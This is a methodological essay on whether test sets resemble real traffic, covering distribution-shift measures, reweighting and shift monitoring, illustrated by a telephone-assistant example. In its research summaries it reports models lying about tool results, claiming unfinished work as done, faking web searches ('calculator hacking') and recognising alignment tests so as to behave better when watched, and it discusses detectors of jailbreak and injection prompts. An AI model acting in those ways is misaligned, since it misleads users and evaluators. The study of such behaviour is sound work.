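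Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, studied the problem more thoroughly. They took 12 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and fitted lines to the classifiers' results on images artificially damaged by, for example, fog, noise and compression. They then predicted accuracy on other artificial changes, such as blur, and on six collections that differ from ImageNet because of how people gathered them. These include newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. The table shows the average prediction error in percentage points.

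| Basis of the prediction | New artificial changes | Natural changes |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that accuracy stays the same | 32.8 | 23.4 |
| AUC of a classifier that separates the two collections | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Proxy A-distance from the same kind of classifier | 5.2 | 33.5 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| Change in the image classifier's confidence | 3.9 | 5.0 |

On new artificial changes, all of these measures predicted accuracy well. On natural changes, the AUC was barely better than assuming that accuracy stayed the same, and the proxy A-distance was worse. The results also depended on which artificial changes were used to fit the lines. When Guillory and colleagues used the other group, the AUC's average error on natural changes fell from 20.7 points to 13.3.

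The AUC looked much better once the actual drops were known. Among the natural collections, it correlated with those drops more strongly than the Fréchet distance or MMD did, but an evaluator making a prediction doesn't have the drops. The lines fitted to damaged images had the wrong slope for sketches and video frames, so the AUC's predictions were poor even though it ranked the collections fairly well. An evaluator should therefore check whether a study reports a correlation calculated afterwards or the error of predictions made without knowing the drops.

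These studies seem to disagree mainly because some use distance to predict performance within one kind of difference and others across kinds. If all the differences come from added noise, for example, more noise makes images both more distant and harder to classify. Elsahar and Gallé also fitted and tested their lines on one kind of difference, that between product categories. Guillory and colleagues fitted theirs on one kind and tested them on another.

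The telephone company could easily mislead itself in this way. Suppose its staff add more and more typing errors to their exam questions. Each round makes the questions easier to tell from the originals and harder for the assistant to answer, so a plot of one against the other shows a neat line. Real customers then send messages like "is there an outage tonight". A classifier easily separates these from exam questions, so the staff would predict many failures from the line, but the assistant answers nearly all of these messages correctly.

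The change in confidence predicted accuracy better on natural changes because it depends on the model as well as the inputs. An image classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen label. The simplest version predicts that if average confidence is ten points lower on the new images, accuracy will be ten points lower too. That version missed by 7.2 points on natural changes, and fitting a line reduced the error to 5.0.

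Predictions based on confidence can also be wrong. On photographs that people had chosen because image classifiers get them wrong, predictions from the change in confidence missed by 39 points, though those from the AUC missed by 94. When Guillory and colleagues fitted lines to natural changes and used them to predict results under artificial ones, the Fréchet distance did better than confidence. Deng and Zheng counted every answer above a confidence threshold as correct, and on digits this missed by 18 points even at the best threshold they tried. An assistant that writes free text also has no single probability that corresponds to being right. If the company shortens its return period without updating the assistant, the assistant will give the old answer as confidently as before.

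### Prompts from other users and other sources

Seegmiller and Preum compared distance with results for prompts that people had sent to a chatbot. They divided the English prompts in WildChat by time, user group and place. For time, they split the prompts into 12 equal-sized batches in date order, which they call months. They grouped users by when they first used the service and how many prompts they sent per day. The places are nine cities and regions, including Paris, Tokyo and California.

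They built 192 pairs in which one slice of WildChat supplied training data and another supplied test prompts. For each pair, they trained a small language model on prompts and ChatGPT's answers from the first slice. They also trained an "oracle", a copy of the same starting model, on the second slice minus the test prompts. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer each time. They did this with three starting models, which gave 57,600 comparisons.

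| Slices differ in | MAUVE (1 means no difference) | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Distance was informative within the time comparisons, since the prompts became less similar and the model lost more often as the lag between training and test prompts grew. But it was not informative for comparing time differences with user-group differences. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different months, yet the loss rate was twice as high. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for the time comparisons, and a loss rate of 77%.

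Part of this contrast comes from how Seegmiller and Preum trained the oracles. To test on month 5, they trained an oracle on months 0 to 5 and compared it with, for example, a model trained on months 0 to 2. Both models learned from the first three months, and only about a sixth of the oracle's training data came from month 5. In the user-group comparisons, the oracle was trained only on data from the group that supplied the test prompts, while the other model was trained on none of that group's data. The oracle therefore had a much larger advantage in those comparisons, regardless of how different the prompts were.

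Templates may have increased that advantage. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so the heavy users' prompts used to train an oracle probably included close copies of some test prompts.

The experiment compares two models on the same prompts to see which training data were better, so it also doesn't measure a transfer gap. A general-purpose assistant might lose 87% of comparisons with a specialist and still do as well on customers' messages as on test questions. The paper's "73% average loss" is the share of comparisons lost, averaged over the three kinds of difference. It doesn't mean that quality fell by 73%, because a loss rate doesn't show how much better the winning answers were.

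In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) describes a case in which a test result was too high. Fomin trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, using a language model's internal activity as it read them. The data were about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B as the reader, the usual check, cross-validation on all the datasets mixed together, gave an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing, the AUC was 0.912. Across four language models, cross-validation overstated the AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points, where one point is 0.01.

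Another classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. This is a serious problem for cross-validation because 11 of the 17 datasets in the main comparison contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. A detector can label those prompts correctly by recognising their source, without having learned what distinguishes an attack from a harmless prompt.

Here, easy separation would have been a correct warning, but much less useful for estimating how wrong the results were. For six datasets with their own official test sets, Fomin compared the detector's accuracy on those test sets with its accuracy when it had trained on none of the dataset's prompts. The difference was 1.2 points for one dataset and 25.4 for another. On a dataset of attacks hidden in tool outputs, the detector caught 98.9% of the attacks when Llama-3.1-8B processed the prompts and none when Qwen-3.5-2B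 did. The prompts were identical, so no distance calculated from them alone could have predicted both results.

The separation may not have caused the overstatement, either. Fomin identified 14 internal features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Removing the directions in the language model's activity that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts explain the gap. The signals that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so cleaning the data until the datasets look alike could also remove useful information.

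### Changing one thing at a time

In most of these comparisons, the tasks changed along with the wording, so a drop could come from either. *RealSWE* (2026) describes a coding benchmark that separates the two effects. It uses the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 731 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a model has to solve problems in existing software. The designers sort the text of each original problem statement by the kind of information it contains, then build more realistic requests from those pieces without rewriting them. The model still has to solve the same problem, so a difference in success between the two versions measures the effect of changing the request.

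Reusing the original text avoids the problem with Xiong and colleagues' role-play prompts, some of which became different tasks when rewritten. But it also means the new requests can't contain any information the original lacked. The designers rejected another benchmark, DeepSWE, partly because the best of the four models they considered solved none of its tasks even from the original statements. A success rate of 0% can't fall, so even very unrealistic requests would have shown no gap.

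Williams and colleagues forecast how often a new model will misbehave by having it continue conversations that users had with its predecessor, a method they call *deployment simulation*. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and GPT-5 Thinking then grades the replies for each known kind. The share of replies that show a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast for that kind. After the release, the researchers grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecasts.

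They studied four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The sample leaves out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of the traffic. The 20 faults they tracked range from harassment and extremist content to lying about what a tool returned.

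The replayed conversations were very hard to tell from real ones, at least for GPT-5.2. When a fresh copy of that model judged complete transcripts, it labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as evaluations. For six groups of traditional tests, including coding, mathematics and scheming scenarios, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. GPT-5.2 had written the replies in all three kinds of transcript, so the judge couldn't separate them by recognising another model's style.

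The judge labels traditional tests and real traffic "evaluation" at rates that differ by more than 93 percentage points, so the total variation distance between them is at least 0.93. But the figure for replayed conversations comes from a favourable case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own deployment, while a forecast for a new model has to use conversations with an older one.

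GPT-5.2 mentioned unprompted in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of the scheming scenarios, 1.2% of the task-cheating tests and none of the ability tests, although it recognised nearly all of them when asked. The rate in real conversations was 0.018%.

### How good the forecasts were

The study doesn't settle whether traditional tests, which are so easy to recognise, gave worse forecasts than replayed conversations, because it compared replayed conversations with a different kind of test. That test, OpenAI's *Challenging Prompts*, consists of real messages from ChatGPT users that OpenAI selected because earlier models had responded to them badly. Williams and colleagues measured recognition on the six groups of traditional tests but not on these prompts. The Challenging Prompts gave worse forecasts than replayed conversations. Since real users wrote all the prompts,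 the likely reason is that the selection was unrepresentative.

The Challenging Prompts did give worse forecasts than deployment simulation about whether disallowed content would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). The difference comes from five cases, three of which involve extremist content. The Challenging Prompts recorded no unsafe replies from any model for that content, so they couldn't show a change. An evaluator also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5 or more. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

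The forecasts of the rates themselves had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of fault and model. The correlation is high partly because some faults are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's real rates.

The test on GPT-5.4 was the strictest because the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They registered a first set before the model's release in March 2026 and replaced it in April after improving the simulation, still without seeing the results. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

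| Fault | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the large rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but repeating last period's rate would have been better for three of the five faults in the table. Over all 20 faults, the simulation was closer than last period's rate for 11, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates had changed less. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which favors a forecast that repeats the old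 rates.

The simulation's forecasts were closer to the observed rates than the Challenging Prompts forecasts for 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). They had been closer for 8 of 9 before the researchers corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts. Because the researchers found the mistake after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the corrected result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

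The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about three. The simulation was more useful for detecting this behaviour than for estimating its rate. The researchers went back to GPT-5.1, the first model to behave this way, and found that auditing simulated replies would have revealed the behaviour before release.

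### Errors that prompts can't explain

A forecast can be wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues measured these effects separately. They measured the effect of the environment by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment and comparing the rates in the simulation with those in the real deployment. The conversations came from the same traffic, so any difference beyond chance had to come from how the simulation produced the replies. They measured the effect of the prompts by comparing, within the simulation, GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from its own deployment with its replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment.

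The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. A classifier comparing the prompts from GPT-5.4's deployment with those in the simulation would have scored about 0.5 despite this error. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software used to generate replies and the software ChatGPT uses, which they have since fixed.

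Tools are a harder problem because a coding agent may run hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and services outside the conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had another language model make up the tools' responses for about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used its coding agent. Judged by another language model, the simulated continuations had a realism win rate of only 11.6%. This rose to 49.5%, almost parity, when the researchers gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

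When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones, as we would expect if simulations that are hard to distinguish from real sessions also give correct results. But the researchers had adjusted the simulator over eight rounds to fool this judge, while also making the judge stricter, so another judge might be better at telling the two apart. To show that greater realism made the rates more accurate, they would also have to compare these rates with those from the simulator version that fooled the judge only 11.6% of the time.

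The choice of prompts made some difference to the forecasts' accuracy. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, which outsiders can use without seeing OpenAI's logs. These forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. If a fault occurs 100 times in 100,000 replies, an error of 1.75 means a forecast of 57 or 175, and 2.44 means 41 or 244. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

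This is some evidence that prompts less like current traffic give worse forecasts. It compares only two sources of prompts, which differ in age, users and selection, so it can't show how quickly the error grows with distance. Recent traffic can also give poor forecasts. The rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation.

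## Deciding what to do with a high score

Evaluation results were wrong in some studies that found a high AUC but not in others, so an evaluator should investigate a high score before discarding the test set or ignoring it. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and the evaluator can stop once they know enough to make their decision.

1. Find out which cues the classifier relies on. Remove the cosmetic ones and run it again.
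2. Sort the test items by the classifier's score and check whether the evaluated model's results change along that order.
3. If they do, and the test set contains enough traffic-like items, reweight the results to match traffic.
4. Work out correct answers for a random sample of real traffic and compare the model's result there with the reweighted one.
5. If the two disagree, or whole kinds of traffic are missing from the test set, rebuild the test set or claim less for it.

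### Which cues to remove

To find out whether a cue, such as a fixed system prompt, affects the evaluated model, the evaluator can run the model on 200 test items with the cue and on the same items without it. Rerunning the classifier without the cue doesn't show this. If the model's results match, the cue doesn't affect that model, and the evaluator can remove it from the classifier's input. If they differ, the evaluator has to change the test itself.

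Medical researchers also have to choose which variables to include when they model propensity scores. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* recommends using subject knowledge to select only variables that affect the outcome. A variable that affects only which group a person belongs to improves the separation between groups but makes the corrected estimate noisier. Timestamp format is usually this kind of variable in a test set.

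It is also possible to remove too many cues. Fomin found a small average loss after removing dataset-identifying signals, but that average included a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset and a loss of 34.4 on another. It is safer to report the AUC both with and without the cues.

### A test set in five bins

Suppose the telephone company now has 1,000 test questions, and a classifier separates them from customers' messages with an AUC of 0.99, mostly because the testing software adds the same instruction to every question. The assistant does equally well without the instruction, so the staff remove it, and the AUC falls to 0.90. They then sort the questions into five bins by classifier score, using for each question a classifier that was not trained on it. They set the bin boundaries before looking at the assistant's results.

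| Bin | Test questions | Share of traffic | Weight per question | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most test-like) | 500 | 2% | 0.04 | 90% |
| 2 | 250 | 8% | 0.32 | 88% |
| 3 | 150 | 15% | 1 | 84% |
| 4 | 75 | 30% | 4 | 76% |
| 5 (most traffic-like) | 25 | 45% | 18 | 72% |

The assistant's success rate on the questions falls from bin to bin, from 90% in bin 1 to 75% in bins 4 and 5 combined. The difference is 15 points, give or take 9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

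Weighting each bin's success rate by its share of traffic lowers the score from a raw 87.1% to 76.6%. Tipton (2013), in *Improving Generalizations From Experiments Using Propensity Score Subclassification*, explores this kind of estimate as a way to apply an experiment's result to a wider population.

The 95% margin of error on the reweighted score is ±8.5 points, and the 25 questions in bin 5 account for 87% of the variance. That bin had 18 successes out of 25, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 86%. The effective sample size of the whole test set is about 106.

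Evaluators sometimes cap large weights to reduce this noise. If the staff cap the weight in bin 5 at 4, the effective sample size rises to 238, but the estimate moves from 76.6% to 79.1%, back towards the raw score. The cap makes bin 5 count for 15% of the total when it should count for 45%.

If a different assistant succeeded on 87% of the questions in every bin, its reweighted score would also be 87%, with the same AUC of 0.90. But the margin would still be 6.4 points, so equal success rates across the bins are less reassuring than they look. Bin 5 may also contain customers' messages on subjects that none of its 25 test questions cover, which is a good reason to read some of the messages and some of the questions.

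### Labelling real traffic

The staff could instead take 200 random customer messages, have the assistant answer them, and judge each answer themselves. At a success rate near 77%, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, which is narrower than the margin from 1,000 reweighted questions. This method doesn't require density ratios or the assumption of covariate shift, but it does require a random sample and staff who can tell what the right answer was. The new assistant can answer logged messages before its release, but the staff won't see how the customers would have replied to it.

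Choosing which messages to label can reduce the margin further. If the staff label 80 messages from bin 4 and 120 from bin 5, and pool them with the existing test questions, the margin falls to about 4 points. But this estimate again assumes that test questions and real messages in the same bin are equally hard.

The staff can test that assumption with a random sample. About 90 of 200 random messages will fall in bin 5, and the staff can compare the success rate there with the 72% from the test questions. The margin of error is about 20 points, so the comparison would reveal only a large difference.

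*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) turns this comparison into a general method. It splits a fall in performance into two parts, one caused by different inputs and the other by different outcomes on inputs that both sources share. Reweighting can address the first part if the samples overlap enough, but the second requires new answers. The average can also hide a large fall in one group, so *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) searches for the subgroups that lose most from each cause. If the assistant's results fell mainly on questions about returns, the company would have reason to check whether its returns policy had changed.

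It is tempting to have a language model judge the answers, since it can grade thousands. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction for the judge's mistakes. If the judge accepts a share q₁ of correct answers, rejects a share q₀ of incorrect ones and accepts a share p of all answers, the true success rate is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

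A judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones would accept 79.8% of the assistant's answers when 76.6% are right. The formula recovers the 76.6%, but people have to grade some answers to estimate q₀ and q₁. If the staff grade 200 random messages and the judge grades an unlimited number, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of error of 6.2 points, slightly worse than using the 200 human grades alone. With a judge that accepts only 10% of incorrect answers, the margin would be 3.9 points.

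### Rebuilding the test set or claiming less

If the company expects to test many versions of its assistant, it should replace most of the staff's questions with logged messages. A random sample of a thousand messages would give a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. The old questions are still useful for comparing new versions with past ones, as long as the company reports their results separately. The logged messages will become less like current traffic over time, so the company should record when they were sent.

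If the company can't label traffic, perhaps because nobody can establish whether a fault was fixed, it can limit its claim to the part of traffic that the test covers well. Bins 1 to 3 contain 90% of the test questions and a quarter of the traffic, and their reweighted success rate is 86%, give or take 4 points. The company could then claim "about 86% on the quarter of messages that most resemble our test". This is narrower than "87% of customers' messages", but the data support it much better.

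Researchers make the same restriction when two groups barely overlap. *Teaching hospitals and their influence on survival after valve replacement procedures* reports a propensity model with an AUC of 0.91 and very uneven weights, the largest of which was 505. Limiting the analysis to propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9 reduced the largest weight to about 10, but the result no longer describes patients outside that range.

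### Doubly robust estimates

An evaluator can also predict the outcome on each item and use the weights only to correct the predictions. For an average result, the method of Guerdan and colleagues amounts to

average of μ(x) over traffic + average of w(x) × (y − μ(x)) over the test set,

where μ(x) is the predicted outcome on input x, y is the actual outcome and w(x) is the density ratio. The first term applies the predictions to real traffic, and the second uses test items to estimate how far off the predictions are. If the predicted success rate for the telephone company's traffic is 80%, and actual success on the reweighted test items is 3.4 points below the prediction, the estimate is 76.6%.

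Statisticians call this estimate *doubly robust* because it is correct on average if either the predictions or the weights are correct. The second term averages zero when the predictions are perfect, whatever the weights are, and it cancels any error in the predictions when the weights are perfect. When both are imperfect, the bias depends on the product of the two errors, so a fairly good predictor can make up for mediocre weights.

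Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on three partly or wholly simulated datasets for which they knew the true average rating. Their weights also corrected for raters who dropped out. With plain reweighting, the 95% intervals contained the true average in at most 7% of trials. That share was between 32% and 85% with a doubly robust method that estimated the two parts of each weight separately, and between 86% and 100% with one that learned the whole weight directly.

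Plain reweighting did worst on conversations from the PRISM dataset. The test sample came from users whom researchers had steered towards controversial topics, and the target sample came from users who had not been steered. Reweighting missed the true average by 25 points on a 100-point scale, while the unweighted average missed by 1.3. An evaluator with badly estimated density ratios may therefore do better to use the unweighted average.

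Neither method can make up for traffic that the test set hardly covers. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) studied a related problem, predicting the quality of a new system's answers from an old system's logged answers. There the answers change instead of the prompts, but the difficulty with the weights is similar. They smoothed the weights until the effective sample size rose from under 1% of the sample to over 80%. Comparing two systems by their reweighted results still identified the better one only 47% of the time, which is about chance. The old system had rarely written the kind of answer that the new one typically gives.

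They derive a minimum for the standard error of any such estimate. If some region contains a share α of the target but only a share β of the n available items, and outcomes in that region have a standard deviation of at least σ, the standard error is at least

σα / √(βn).

For bin 5, α is 0.45, β is 0.025, n is 1,000 and σ is about 0.45. The minimum is 0.040, or a margin of 7.9 points. So nearly all of the 8.5-point margin in the five-bin example comes from having only 25 questions in bin 5, and no choice of weights would remove it.

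Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on logged answers unless at least 70% of them fall in the region that holds the most typical 90% of the new system's answers. In the telephone example, bins 3 to 5 hold 90% of the traffic but only 25% of the test questions. The 70% threshold suits their purpose of detecting differences of about 2 points with 5,000 prompts, so an evaluator with other needs should work out the margin instead.

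Their preferred method doesn't use the weights. Each new system answers the prompts itself, a judge model grades the answers, and a small set of trusted labels calibrates the grades. In their tests, where GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, the method ranked pairs of systems correctly 94% of the time. They then check the calibration on a few trusted labels for each system. The calibration failed for a deliberately unhelpful system, whose calibrated grades were too high by 0.31 on average. When the check fails, they recalibrate or decline to state how good the system is. A company could apply the same rule to a reweighted test score.

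### Variables missing from the text

All these corrections can fail when the test set and traffic differ in something neither the classifier nor the predictor receives. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) describes two ways this happens. The information may be outside the text, such as facts about the writer, or in the text but missing from the embedding.

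Suppose half of the customers in bin 5 have already called about the same fault and don't mention it, while all the test questions describe first contacts. If the assistant resolves 50% of the repeat callers' problems and 72% of everyone else's, the success rate in bin 5 is 61% and the overall rate is 71.7%, almost 5 points below the reweighted estimate. The AUC doesn't reflect this difference because the two groups' messages read alike.

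Lin and colleagues put a limit on the resulting bias. In the worst case it is

C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

Here σ² is the average squared error of the outcome predictions on the test set, and ν² is the average squared density ratio. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in outcomes that the omitted variables would explain. C_D² is the proportion by which those variables would raise ν².

For the five bins, σ × ν is about 1.02. If C_Y² and C_D² are both 0.05, the reweighted score could be off by 5.1 points on top of its sampling margin, and if both are 0.10, by 10.2 points. The evaluator can't determine either value from unlabelled traffic, but can get plausible values by leaving out an available variable, such as the type of fault, and measuring how much its absence matters.

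A high AUC is not evidence that the classifier has all the relevant variables. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* describes simulations in which leaving an important interaction between two variables out of a propensity model lowered its average AUC only from 0.83 to 0.81 in one case and from 0.826 to 0.820 in another.

### Monitoring for harm instead of change

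If the company ran the classifier on each week's messages after release and investigated every difference from the previous week, it would be investigating constantly, because traffic always changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that a warning system should ignore changes that leave a model's results about as good as before.

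Their method monitors outcomes. The evaluator computes an upper confidence limit U on the failure rate in the original test, and chooses a tolerance ε, the increase that would be acceptable. As labelled results arrive from traffic, the evaluator keeps updating a lower confidence limit L on the failure rate there, and raises the alarm when

L > U + ε.

An ordinary confidence limit would eventually raise a false alarm if someone checked it often enough. Podkopaev and Ramdas use limits that hold simultaneously at all times, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level.

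For the telephone company, the failure rate on the test is 12.9% and U is about 15%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds when L passes 20%. If the true failure rate in use is 23.4%, triggering the alarm would take over 400 labelled messages with ordinary limits, and more with limits that hold at all times.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this on a neural network trained to read clean images of handwritten digits. They set a tolerance of 10 points and tested the network on images distorted in several visible ways. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently caused an alarm, although a person would arguably find that the mildest change. In photographs with three levels of added fog, only the heaviest was consistently harmful. A classifier trained to tell distorted images from clean ones would probably have detected many of the harmless distortions too.

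The drawback is that someone has to keep labelling. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce this work by having another model label a large batch in each round and using a few true labels to correct that model's errors. The limit on false alarms holds even if the labelling model is inaccurate. In one case study, they monitor a language model this way, with a second language model as the judge.

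When traffic is changing, both methods track the average failure rate since monitoring began, so a long period with few failures can delay an alarm. If the assistant fails on 13% of messages for ten weeks and on 33% after that, the running average takes over three more weeks to reach 18%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a method that tests for a change in the rate, and its expected delay is shorter when the increase in failures is larger.

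Some tests for harmful shifts need no labels from traffic. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) introduces the Detectron, which trains an ensemble of classifiers that can reject an input instead of labelling it, and uses the rejection rate as a sign of harmful shift. It performed well on image and tabular data with as few as ten new examples. But it tests for covariate shift, so it could easily miss the harm when the company shortens its return period and customers keep asking the same questions.

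### Rates, rankings and searches for failures

A high AUC is a serious warning against using an evaluation score to estimate how often something happens in use. The company shouldn't quote 87.1% as the share of customers' problems that its assistant resolves until it has reweighted the score or labelled some traffic. This standard is reasonable even though classifiers can separate some collections of real chats from each other with 87% accuracy. Those collections record different users, and nobody should expect a success rate measured on one to hold exactly on another. A claim about a rate always concerns particular traffic, and checking it on 200 messages is usually practical.

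A high score is a weaker warning when the goal is to rank two models, because anything that makes traffic harder for both models equally cancels out. The ranking can still reverse, though. Suppose a second assistant succeeds on 84%, 84%, 83%, 82% and 81% of the questions in the five bins. It scores lower than the first assistant on the test (83.6% against 87.1%) but higher after reweighting (81.9% against 76.6%). The table of bins shows this risk, because the first assistant leads in bins 1 to 3 and trails in bins 4 and 5. If one assistant led in every bin, no change in the mix of bins could reverse the order, although differences between test questions and traffic within a bin still could.

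Evaluators should expect a high AUC from a test built to provoke rare failures, because its prompts are deliberately unlike ordinary traffic. If one of those prompts gets the assistant to reveal another customer's address, the failure is real no matter how unusual the prompt was.

Some differences between adversarial test scenarios and real traffic can make an evaluation less valid. If a scenario depends on a tool that the product doesn't have, a failure in the test may be impossible in real use. The model may also recognise the scenario as a test and behave better than it otherwise would, which makes a clean result less reassuring. The evaluator should check whether a real attacker could send the same input and get the same response from the surrounding software. Real attacks, if available, are a better comparison sample than ordinary traffic.

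### Cut-offs and tuned test sets

A high AUC does not by itself show that a test set fails. Even with an optimal classifier, an AUC of 0.8 is compatible with a transfer gap anywhere from zero to 60 points. *Measuring Clinical Trial Generalizability* compares five measures in simulated trials and supports using the AUC to sort trials into levels of generalizability, with 0.5 to 0.8 in the same band as a similarity index of 0.8 to 1. However, those simulations used seven chosen patient characteristics and one size of treatment effect.

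Data from real patients also give little support for a fixed cut-off. In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation*, de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) used data from 14 groups of people with bleeding around the brain. They left out each group in turn, fitted a model of recovery to the others and tested it on the missing group. They also trained a classifier to tell the missing group's patients from the rest, and its AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.93. Their published figures give a correlation of only about 0.01 between that AUC and how well the recovery model ranked patients by risk. The easiest group to separate had an average ranking score of 0.74, while the worst score, 0.53, came from a group with an AUC of 0.79.

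The same figures give a different result for the overall level of risk, where the correlation between the classifier's AUC and the size of the error is 0.56. This fits the view that separation matters more for rates. But the correlation falls to 0.30 without one group of 60 patients. The classifier also used the patients' outcomes, so an unusual recovery rate alone made a group easier to separate.

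A cut-off is better used to decide when to investigate further than to decide whether an evaluation is valid. The telephone company might decide to examine its results by bin whenever the AUC exceeds that of its six-month reference run by 0.1. It should choose the figure before seeing the score, as *Objective study validity diagnostics* recommends for medical researchers. That paper describes even the familiar guideline of 0.25 standard deviations as only partly supported by simulations.

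Any cut-off also gives people a reason to edit the test set until it passes. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) shows how misleading a pass obtained this way can be. It describes classifiers that identify which language model is operating a web browser from its actions and their timing. On a simulated shopping site, standardising the models' prompts cut one classifier's score from 0.917 to 0.443, where 1 is perfect. But a new classifier trained on the standardised sessions scored 0.955, because the sessions still differed in features the first classifier had not learned to use.

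The company would also get a false pass if its staff rewrote the exam questions in lower case, added typing errors and stopped when their usual classifier scored 0.55. The questions might still include relevant facts that real customers leave out. After such edits, someone else should train a new classifier, preferably of a different type, on the edited questions and fresh traffic. A labelled sample of traffic is a better safeguard, because editing the test questions can't change the assistant's success rate on real messages.

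### What to report

Documentation is one of the four stages into which RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) divides the evaluation of general-purpose AI. For a distinguishability test, a reader needs enough detail to repeat the comparison and to judge whether it matters for the claim. The telephone company's report could fit in a short table:

| Item | Entry |
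|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate the share of customers' problems that the assistant resolves |
| Samples | 1,000 staff-written questions and 1,000 random opening messages from last month, with duplicates on the same side of each split |
| Classifier | Logistic regression on embeddings, five-fold cross-validation |
| AUC | 0.90 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.92), or 0.99 with the testing software's instruction left in |
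| Reference runs | 0.51 for two halves of last month's traffic, 0.62 for traffic six months apart |
| Main cues | Full sentences, complete details, no mention of earlier messages |
| Outcome by score | 90%, 88%, 84%, 76% and 72%, from 500, 250, 150, 75 and 25 questions |
| Result | 87.1% on the test, 76.6% after reweighting, give or take 8.5 points |
| Labelled traffic | None yet, 200 random messages planned before release |
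| Known omissions | Whether the customer has called before, and any subject absent from the test |
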